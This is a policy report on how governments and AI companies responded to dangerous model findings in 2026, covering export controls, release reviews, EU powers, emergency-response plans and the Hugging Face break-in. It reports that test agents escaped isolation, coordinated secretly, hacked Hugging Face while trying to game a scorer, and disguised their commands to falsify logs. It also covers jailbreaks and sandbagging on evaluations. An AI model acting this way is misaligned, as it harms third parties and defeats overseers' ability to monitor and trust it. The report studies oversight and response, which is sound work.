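The government handled OpenAI's next release differently. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It had planned to release them to everyone at once, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government had approved a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days after the announcement.

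A request has practical advantages over an order. Nobody lost a product they were already using, OpenAI could prepare for the limits, and the chosen partners could start work immediately. The government also needed no special legal authority, because OpenAI agreed.

It is unclear how freely the company agreed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, argues that the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler's testimony supports this. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that gives in to such a request has no formal decision to challenge in court, and the government does not have to give its reasons.

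Even a short delay can hurt a company if customers turn to its competitors. The geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the new limits could slow American developers and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

### The review that nobody outside can read

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to make government involvement more regular. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a voluntary review of the most capable models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the process. A developer submits a model, and the government tests its cyber abilities against a classified benchmark. If the model is capable enough, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the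 government access for up to 30 days (an earlier draft of the order allowed 90) before any other trusted partner gets it, and the two sides choose those partners together.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the order also created a clearinghouse to check reported software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licences for releasing models. Before the middle of the month, however, Anthropic needed a licence under a different law.

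The White House announced in early August that it had completed the review framework on time, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that the framework being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials showed the document to selected companies, which could not photograph it.

The publicly known details come from people who attended those briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, developers must keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. These officials encouraged companies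 to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to correct a serious problem.

The final version of the framework also did not include a process for companies to report publicly on harm that their unreleased models cause, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July, was an example of such harm.

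Officials have good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and a published list of tests might suggest methods to attackers. These reasons don't justify hiding the rules on who decides, how long the review takes or how a company can object. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

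CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters for UK AISI, which relies on developers voluntarily giving it early access to their models.

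The White House has since added a separate voluntary accord under which companies police themselves. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither step would let the government stop a release.

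### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act gave the European Commission powers over general-purpose models before it needed them. The Commission can demand documents from a model's developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code.

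If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce the risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that refuses one can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

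The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections take time, and the Act sets no timetable for an evaluation. If a universal jailbreak of a model like Fable 5 appeared on a Friday evening, the Commission would probably have to persuade the developer to act voluntarily, at least for the first few days.

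The table compares the four measures.

| | Speed | Precision | Legal basis | Openness about reasons | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter to Anthropic | Less than five hours from receipt to shutdown | Poor: aimed at foreigners but shut out everybody | Disputed | Private letter that journalists obtained | Courts, but mainly on whether officials had the power |
| Request to OpenAI | In place at launch; 12 days until approval of a broad release | Good: one family of models, with access for chosen partners | Not needed, because OpenAI agreed | OpenAI disclosed the request | None, because there was no formal decision |
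| US pre-release review | Up to 30 days before partners get access | Hard to judge, because the threshold is classified | Executive order; voluntary | Framework unpublished as of 13 October | None in the published order |
| European Commission's powers | No set timetable; probably weeks or months | Good: can address one model and one risk | The AI Act | Must give the developer its reasons | EU courts |

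The American measures are fast but depend heavily on the goodwill and judgement of a few officials. This is a particular problem for Anthropic, which has been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February over being designated a "supply chain risk". Just Security notes that the dispute led some people to suspect the export order was another attempt to single the company out. There is no public proof of this, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when the government acts by private letter. A developer that expects unfair treatment may also be less willing to report its next positive result.

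A better law would combine the speed of Lutnick's letter with the protections in Europe. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if a catastrophic risk is imminent, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

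Such a law could, for example, let officials suspend a model immediately for a few days and require them to give a judge their evidence to extend the suspension. It would also need to specify which test results justify a suspension. CAISI can already test what a model does without its safeguards, but as Hoefer points out, no published standard connects CAISI's findings to particular restrictions.

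### Why none of this works on published weights

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 in an evening because users reached the model through services that could refuse their requests. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't cut off access to copies that other people control or add a new classifier to them.

A government can order the developer of an open model to take down the original files, and perhaps persuade websites to remove their copies, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep using it and share it. An is-informed letter would face a legal problem, because American export rules generally do not apply to software that is already widely available. The federal review framework excludes open models and cannot be interpreted as restricting them after release. The European Commission can order the recall of an open model and fine its developer, but neither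 step would stop existing copies from working.

A government therefore has to act before a developer publishes a model's weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that American officials were considering extending the voluntary review to open-weight models. This would help only with developers that agree to take part, and a Chinese company that plans to publish its weights has little reason to submit them to Washington for 30 days. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not limit Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report.

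Controls on closed models also lose their value as open ones catch up. If an open-weight equivalent appears four to seven months after a closed model, even a permanent ban on the closed one keeps the capability from attackers for only that long. After that, a government can help defenders repair their systems and prosecute people who misuse the open model, but it can no longer control who has the capability.

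## How much planning exists for the days after a positive result?

Researchers have published several plans for responding to a dangerous AI model. Most begin after an accident or after customers have started using the model, and few describe what to do when a test shows that an unreleased model is dangerous. AI companies' frameworks are clearer about how to decide on a release than about how to stop, whom to call and when to resume.

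### Is this step neglected?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations would work together if prevention failed. Mengesha calls proposals on coordination and crisis management "sparse" but does not count them. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much more has been written on evaluation than on response. Counting would be hard because some papers, such as one on monitoring a released model, could be counted as either.

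Mengesha's claim that the subject is neglected comes with a proposal to fill the gap, as such claims often do, but other evidence also suggests that the literature is small. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) found "very little public work" on what to do about a model after release. A few people have evidently written a good part of what exists. All three of these authors later helped write the 2024 proposal for a central coordinator of warnings, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which takes up the idea of deployment corrections, refers to the 2023 work as "our report".

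Some work on AI emergencies is about prevention. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) recommend capability tests, thresholds and safeguards planned in advance. They use a fire-safety analogy to explain their focus, saying they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes.

The claim that this planning has been neglected is weakest for released models, because companies can borrow established incident-response practices from cybersecurity. It is much stronger for unreleased models and for decisions that involve several organisations.

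### Restricting or withdrawing a released model

O'Brien and colleagues describe what a company could do if a released model proves more dangerous than its tests suggested. Testers may have missed something, or users may have found ways to get more out of the model. The possible "deployment corrections" fall into five groups:

- **Users:** block particular people, or keep access only for an approved list.
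- **Frequency:** cap the number of requests or users.
- **Capabilities:** filter the model's answers, or stop customers from retraining it for their own purposes.
- **Uses:** prohibit high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using other software.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model from the market or, at the extreme, destroy it.

A company can combine these measures to fit the danger. In one example, somebody uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to customers who need it for safety-critical work, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it fixes the problem.

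Most of the work has to happen before the emergency. The company writes a plan that lists the risk scenarios, the signs that should trigger a response, the members of the response team and the decisions each member may make, and it trains staff to carry out the plan. Its contracts give it the right to restrict customers' access. It also agrees with customers such as emergency services on a fallback, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

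The plan must also specify who can impose a restriction. O'Brien and colleagues mention the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop it. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose three people independently judge the same evidence, each with a 50% chance of recognising a real danger and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one of them can restrict the model, the company responds to 87.5% of real dangers and 5.9% of harmless cases. If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the company responds to only 12.5% of real dangers.

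It therefore makes sense to let one person impose an easily reversed measure, such as a cap on requests, and to require several people to agree before anyone destroys a model. But colleagues under the same commercial pressure may all miss the same danger, so adding more of them helps less than calculated.

Lifting a restriction also needs a procedure. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Covid-19 vaccine trials, in which several companies paused work after participants fell ill. An independent safety board investigated each case and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed the recommendation. OpenAI did not have to satisfy such a board when it restarted training in August 2026.

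O'Brien and colleagues also imagined a case much like the withdrawal of Fable 5 in 2026. Attackers learn to defeat a model's filters, and the company withdraws the model completely. It considers keeping access for approved customers but fears that attackers could break into their accounts. It then trains new detection systems, tests the fix and restores the service. The main difference is that the hypothetical company makes the decision itself and informs officials, while Anthropic was following a government order it disagreed with. A company that had prepared everything in the 2023 plan could still have had no procedure for responding to such an order.

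Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours. Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific work, after three days, and Anthropic shut off Fable 5 after three days as well. Nobody has yet had to withdraw a leading model that hospitals or power companies have relied on for a year.

### Plans that give the government a larger part

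*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three emergencies: a model that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, tests show that an unreleased model has dangerous abilities, and the developer isn't sure its safeguards are sufficient. The developer uses the model internally anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. Some employees are worried but don't know which official to contact.

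Wasil and colleagues recommend a government hotline staffed by people who would understand the calls, and inspectors based inside AI companies, as the US has at nuclear plants. Inspectors would be more reliable than a hotline because they could see test results without waiting for an employee to risk calling. They also recommend that the government have an AI emergency unit, written plans with triggers for activating them, and regular drills. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators from METR access to its systems, but METR has no power to start a government response.

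Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a leading model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose unacceptable risks to national security. Anything that later weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The response would then have three steps:

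1. The company notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.
2. The agency coordinates emergency containment if the situation calls for it.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model, and can order every relevant developer to strengthen its defences.

This definition would make some positive results reportable even if nobody had been harmed. Suppose a company claimed that its model could not help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. If a researcher then showed that it could, the company would have 24 hours to report this. A company could reduce its duties by making vaguer claims, so somebody would need to check the argument before release. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly released systems, so it would not have covered OpenAI's August 2026 warning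 about Astra, which was still unreleased.

A 24-hour deadline might also be too slow if a model is acting on its own. In a 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the problem. They found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write procedures for passing warnings upwards, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

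The most detailed plan for an unreleased model was written for a hypothetical project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over development of AI that matches people in all cognitive areas. Staff would have to report a capability well before it was dangerous enough to require a pause, which would give leaders time to prepare. Either technical staff or leaders could start an emergency pause.

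Urgent reports would travel through a channel based on CRITIC, the system that carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A private developer could adopt the reporting and pause rules today, but it would need the government's help to build the channel.

China has gone further than most countries in writing official guidance. Zhang and colleagues report that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what to do in each of four phases: prevention, monitoring, response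 and recovery.

These guidelines are triggered by an incident rather than a capability threshold, and Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their proposal would add thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but only for prevention and monitoring. It would help China detect a dangerous model earlier, but it does not specify how responding to one should differ from responding to any other incident.

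### A draft timetable for the first 72 hours

Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, gives the most detailed timetable. It is a forum post, which its author describes as an early-stage proposal meant to attract criticism, and it has not been tested in a real emergency. It covers an incident such as a model that appears to produce a new exploit and evade monitoring:

- **Hours 0–6:** the company saves its logs, records which version of the model was running and, where possible, pauses access. It avoids settling on an explanation.
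- **Hours 6–24:** the company writes a preliminary report that separates what it saw from what it infers, and an independent evaluator examines the evidence.
- **Hours 24–48:** more experts assess the danger, and government officials decide whether to halt access or warn other companies.
- **Hours 48–72:** the public learns whether access has stopped, who is investigating and when to expect the next update.

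Xiyue wants experts to establish what happened and accountable officials to decide what risks and costs society should accept. That would have helped with Fable 5. The public saw no independent check of the bypass before the Commerce Department acted, and Anthropic published its comparison with other models 18 days later.

Three days is too short for a final judgement about many capabilities. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to a firm conclusion. The three-day timetable is more useful for deciding on temporary restrictions while testing continues.

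### What the companies' frameworks specify

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates 12 companies' published frameworks. The researchers did the work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something.

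Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores for individual criteria show which parts of a response the frameworks leave undefined.

| What the framework should specify | Best score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| How to decide whether development or release may go ahead | 75% | 10 of 12 companies scored at least 50% |
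| When to halt because safeguards are inadequate | 50% | Eight companies scored 25% or less |
| How to escalate a warning and respond to an incident | 75% | Five companies scored 10% or less |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 75% | Eight companies scored 0% |
| A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | 10% or less | No company gave a figure such as a maximum jailbreak rate |
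| Freedom for outside evaluators to report without interference | 0% | All 12 companies scored 0% |

Most companies could explain how they would decide on a release, but far fewer had made a firm commitment to stop. METR counted nine companies that set conditions for halting a release but, unlike Stelling and colleagues, did not judge how binding those conditions were. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, says in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model but did not address withdrawing one already on the market.

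Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, so their ratings don't account for private plans or show whether a company keeps its promises. They assessed whether a framework described a procedure but could not tell whether it would work. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third. Anthropic's rating applies to a policy it replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI has since been rewriting its own.

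The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding. Few AI companies have had decades to develop their procedures, as airlines have. The differences between criteria are more informative than the totals, because the same researchers scored every criterion on the same scale.

### Which elements were visible in 2026?

The proposals differ on who leads the response, but together they contain five basic elements. They are most alike on contacts and rehearsals and least detailed on lifting restrictions, which only O'Brien and colleagues treat as a full stage of the response. The table compares these elements with what the public could see of the 2026 responses.

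| Element | What was visible | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | OpenAI's chief executive or his designee made the final decision | No single office led the US government's pre-release reviews |
| Deadlines | OpenAI gave staff 30 minutes to assess the most serious monitoring alerts | None of the four main laws required immediate notice of a positive result on an unreleased model |
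| Contacts | OpenAI and Anthropic worked with US and British government testers | OpenAI took at least 10 days to tell Australia that its system had entered a Medicare portal |
| Criteria for lifting restrictions | OpenAI restarted training after it had put new requirements in place | OpenAI set those requirements after the danger appeared, and the Commerce Department dealt with Anthropic by private letter |
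| Rehearsals | OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences in September | No joint drill by a company and a government is publicly known |

The companies had more of these elements in place for internal decisions than for dealing with governments. OpenAI could stop its own training within days, but Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no agreed scale for jailbreak severity and had to work out how to end the Fable 5 suspension while it was under way. OpenAI's September exercise seriously tested its technical defences, but not whether officials would respond or agree on who was in charge.

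Mengesha proposes a public registry to fill this gap. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for the same set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans. In a case like Fable 5, the authority might have noticed beforehand that a government could order the company to ban foreign users when the company had no reliable way to identify them. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

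### Why is there so little planning?

One likely reason is that tests produce numbers. Researchers can publish a benchmark and use it to compare each new model with earlier ones, but a response plan is harder to score until a drill or an emergency has tested it. A lack of knowledge seems a weaker explanation, because companies could improve a great deal by adopting procedures that others have already written down. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, governance, which includes decision-making and oversight, had the largest gap between the median score (20%) and the score a company could reach by copying the best existing practices (75%).

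Some plans may also be secret. A company has good reason not to tell attackers which signs trigger an alarm or how long its staff take to react. The US government has not published its own review framework. Secrecy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in 2026 OpenAI had to extend its monitoring and move experiments to safer environments after its models had broken into Hugging Face. A secret plan also can't help other organisations prepare unless the company shares it with them privately.

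In explaining the lack of planning, Mengesha emphasises incentives. A company that prepares for emergencies pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Precise triggers also limit what managers can do later and weaken their position in negotiations with regulators. Governments and infrastructure operators share the responsibility, so each party can expect another to prepare. This explanation fits 2026 well, since most of the missing elements were ones that no organisation could have supplied alone.

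### Do detailed plans age too quickly?

A reasonable objection to this planning is that AI changes faster than anyone can revise a detailed plan. OpenAI, for example, had to judge Astra by a framework it was already rewriting. Some of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues listed in 2023 are also dated. Limiting requests per hour is a sensible way to slow down people who misuse a chatbot, but it would not have stopped the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment.

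Other parts of the 2023 plan have lasted much better. A company still needs to know who can cut off access, how to reach that person at night, which customers need a fallback and who must approve the return to normal. These arrangements don't depend on the latest benchmark, so a company can keep them in a stable plan and put test scores, technical triggers and containment methods in an annex that it revises with each major model.

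A plan can also do harm if people trust it too much. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they have neither the staff nor the intention to carry out, and that officials might mistake the filing for preparation. Regular drills are the best protection against this, because they show whether the phone numbers work, whether the fallback can handle the load and whether two people each think the other is in charge.

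## When does a positive result lead to new policy?

A positive result can change a company's plans within days, but evidence of danger is not enough to produce a new law. Lawmakers also have to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and want to vote for it, while dealing with many other problems. The warnings of 2026 led to voluntary agreements, lawsuits and many bills, but by early December Congress had passed no law on dangerous models.

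### Policy windows, focusing events and fading attention

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how such laws come about in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews about US health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately:

- **Problems:** officials come to believe they should do something about a situation, perhaps because of new statistics or a sudden disaster.
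- **Proposals:** specialists draft and revise possible remedies, often for years before anyone in power wants them.
- **Politics:** elections, public opinion and pressure groups change what officials are willing to support.

A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics change. Somebody then has to bring the three streams together before the window closes. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and noted that they often have a favourite proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

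Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to study one way a policy window opens. It defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Such events have more effect when organised experts are ready to use them. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

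In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem tends to fade. People are alarmed at first and expect a quick solution, but most lose interest when they realise how much it would cost. The agencies and programmes that governments create while interest is high often survive, so a short burst of attention can still have lasting effects.

A test result alone is a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition. It may reveal that greater harm is possible, but it has no victims, and the company learns of it before anyone else. Experts can also dispute what it means, especially if the developer has only failed to rule out a capability.

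The theory also predicts that a proposal has a large advantage if it is already drafted. Suppose strong public interest lasts six months, and a legislature needs four months for hearings, bargaining and votes. A finished bill can pass with two months to spare, but a bill that takes three months to write will be a month too late. Legislators in a hurry may therefore copy an older law or accept a text written by the industry.

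The weakness of this theory is that it is easy to fit to any outcome afterwards. An analyst can say that a window was open if a law passes, or that a stream was missing if it fails. The theory is more useful when dates and texts show what existed before an event and what changed after it.

### A test that became a real attack

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part.

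OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in earlier training runs, which were supposed to work in isolation, had found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation. According to the company's technical report, the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary (OpenAI).

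The agents' activity disabled an internal system on 4 July. OpenAI took the system offline, repaired it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the repair did not know about the agents' message board or did not understand its significance.

By 8 July the agents had built a new one. Many were stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved, and they started looking for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

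Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, removed the attackers and reported them to law enforcement. It told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose model they were using.

Safeguards on other companies' models had also slowed the investigation. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack, safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell defenders from attackers. The staff instead used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers.

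OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended. It linked the activity to the attack the next day, informed Hugging Face, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had found the attack before OpenAI did, and the public waited another five days to learn where it came from.

This was a stronger focusing event than a test score because another company had suffered a real attack. It still lacked much of what makes an oil spill or an earthquake politically powerful. Nobody was injured, and most voters had probably never used Hugging Face.

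### What METR's review found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, some after recognising that it went beyond their assigned task.

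The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. This is worrying for any policy that relies on logs to establish what a model did.

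The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the later attack on its own systems. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR stated that its report noted every removal important to its conclusions. The researchers had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and they described these agents as often unreliable.

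METR also acknowledged worrying that a report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but it was not designed to establish whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

### The official inquiries and the lawsuits

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), he received only some of them, a week late. He complained to Sam Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the evidence.

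On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. In a letter, he asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October for answers. He accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were behaving badly and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that METR had not determined when the company knew about the behavior.

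OpenAI's own account partly supports Hawley. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, staff linked the agents' activity to an evaluation and allowed the run to continue. OpenAI says its leaders had not grasped the significance, which may also be true. If so, the failure was in how the company communicated warnings internally, and a law that only required more testing would not have prevented it.

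Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' safety, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify.

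The courts may act before Congress does. On 29 September the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), the suit accuses the company of testing a dangerous product without adequate supervision or safety procedures and then hiding information from the public. Altman rejects that description but calls the incident a complete mistake, and he says OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to safety work in response.

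If either case succeeds, a judge could bind OpenAI without a new statute. But existing law may not cover every such case. At a discussion for congressional staff and others in October, experts said liability may be hard to establish when no person intended an agent's harmful act (Keith 2026, *Panel*). One proposal was compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents.

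### One event, several lessons

People drew different lessons from the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that no company could make AI safe by "working in secret" and that every defender should have broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His staff's trouble with commercial models gave him a practical reason for this view. A government that followed his advice would be wary of restricting open models, even though attackers can use them too.

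Hawley wanted developers to be liable for damage. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said at the hearing. He and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, concluded that developers were losing control of the technology and that advanced AI development should stop until a regulator had set safety rules.

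OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and on 9 September asked for mandatory national safety requirements. Kingdon's theory helps explain why the proposals differ so much, because people could attach remedies they already favoured to the same problem.

The event also drew more attention to some dangers than to others. Most of the new proposals concern agents that break into computers. A model that helped a novice make a biological weapon might be just as dangerous, but Hawley's liability bill would do little about that risk.

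### The measures of 2026

The table lists the main American measures and one agreement with China. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July are the two events that could have prompted most of them.

| Date | Measure | What existed beforehand | Sign that an event influenced it | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on AI and cybersecurity | An earlier draft with a longer review period | Its focus on hacking fits the concerns about Mythos Preview | No |
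| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A 2018 law and its regulations | Strong: officials acted after learning of a bypass | Yes, one company for 18 days |
| June | Frontier Act | Introduced before the Hugging Face break-in | The break-in cannot have prompted it | Not passed |
| July | Illinois's frontier AI law | California's 2025 law, with the same definition of an incident | No clear sign | Yes, from 2027 |
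| Early August | US pre-release review | The June order had set a 60-day deadline | No clear sign | No |
| 23 and 24 September | Bills to ban artificial superintelligence | Sanders announced the plan about two weeks earlier | Sponsors cite AI escaping human control | Not passed |
| 25 September | US-China channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue | Beijing had set out demands before the summit | No direct sign | No |
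| 29 September | White House accord | Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators | Signatories promise to prevent unintended hacking | No |
| 3 December | Deadlines for audits and board reviews under the accord | The September accord | Indirect | No |

The clearest result of the autumn is the White House accord, in which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed that the companies would work with "independent auditors". The companies also promised that their AI tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The behavior they promised to prevent closely matches what happened in July. But the accord is voluntary, so it carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks it.

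The agreement with China came out of a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) listed Beijing's AI demands among the news of 1 September, more than three weeks before the result. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. The channel could help if one country's agents broke into the other's systems, but neither government committed to restricting a model.

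American voters adopted binding rules in November, though mostly about a different problem. They passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Data centres are much easier to campaign about than test results because they are visible and may raise neighbours' electricity bills.

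### Did the warnings cause the measures?

Officials completed the pre-release review within about two weeks of OpenAI's July disclosure, but the June order had already set the deadline, so the timing isn't evidence that they were responding to the disclosure. The break-in probably didn't shape the review much, because officials left out a process for reporting publicly on harm from unreleased models.

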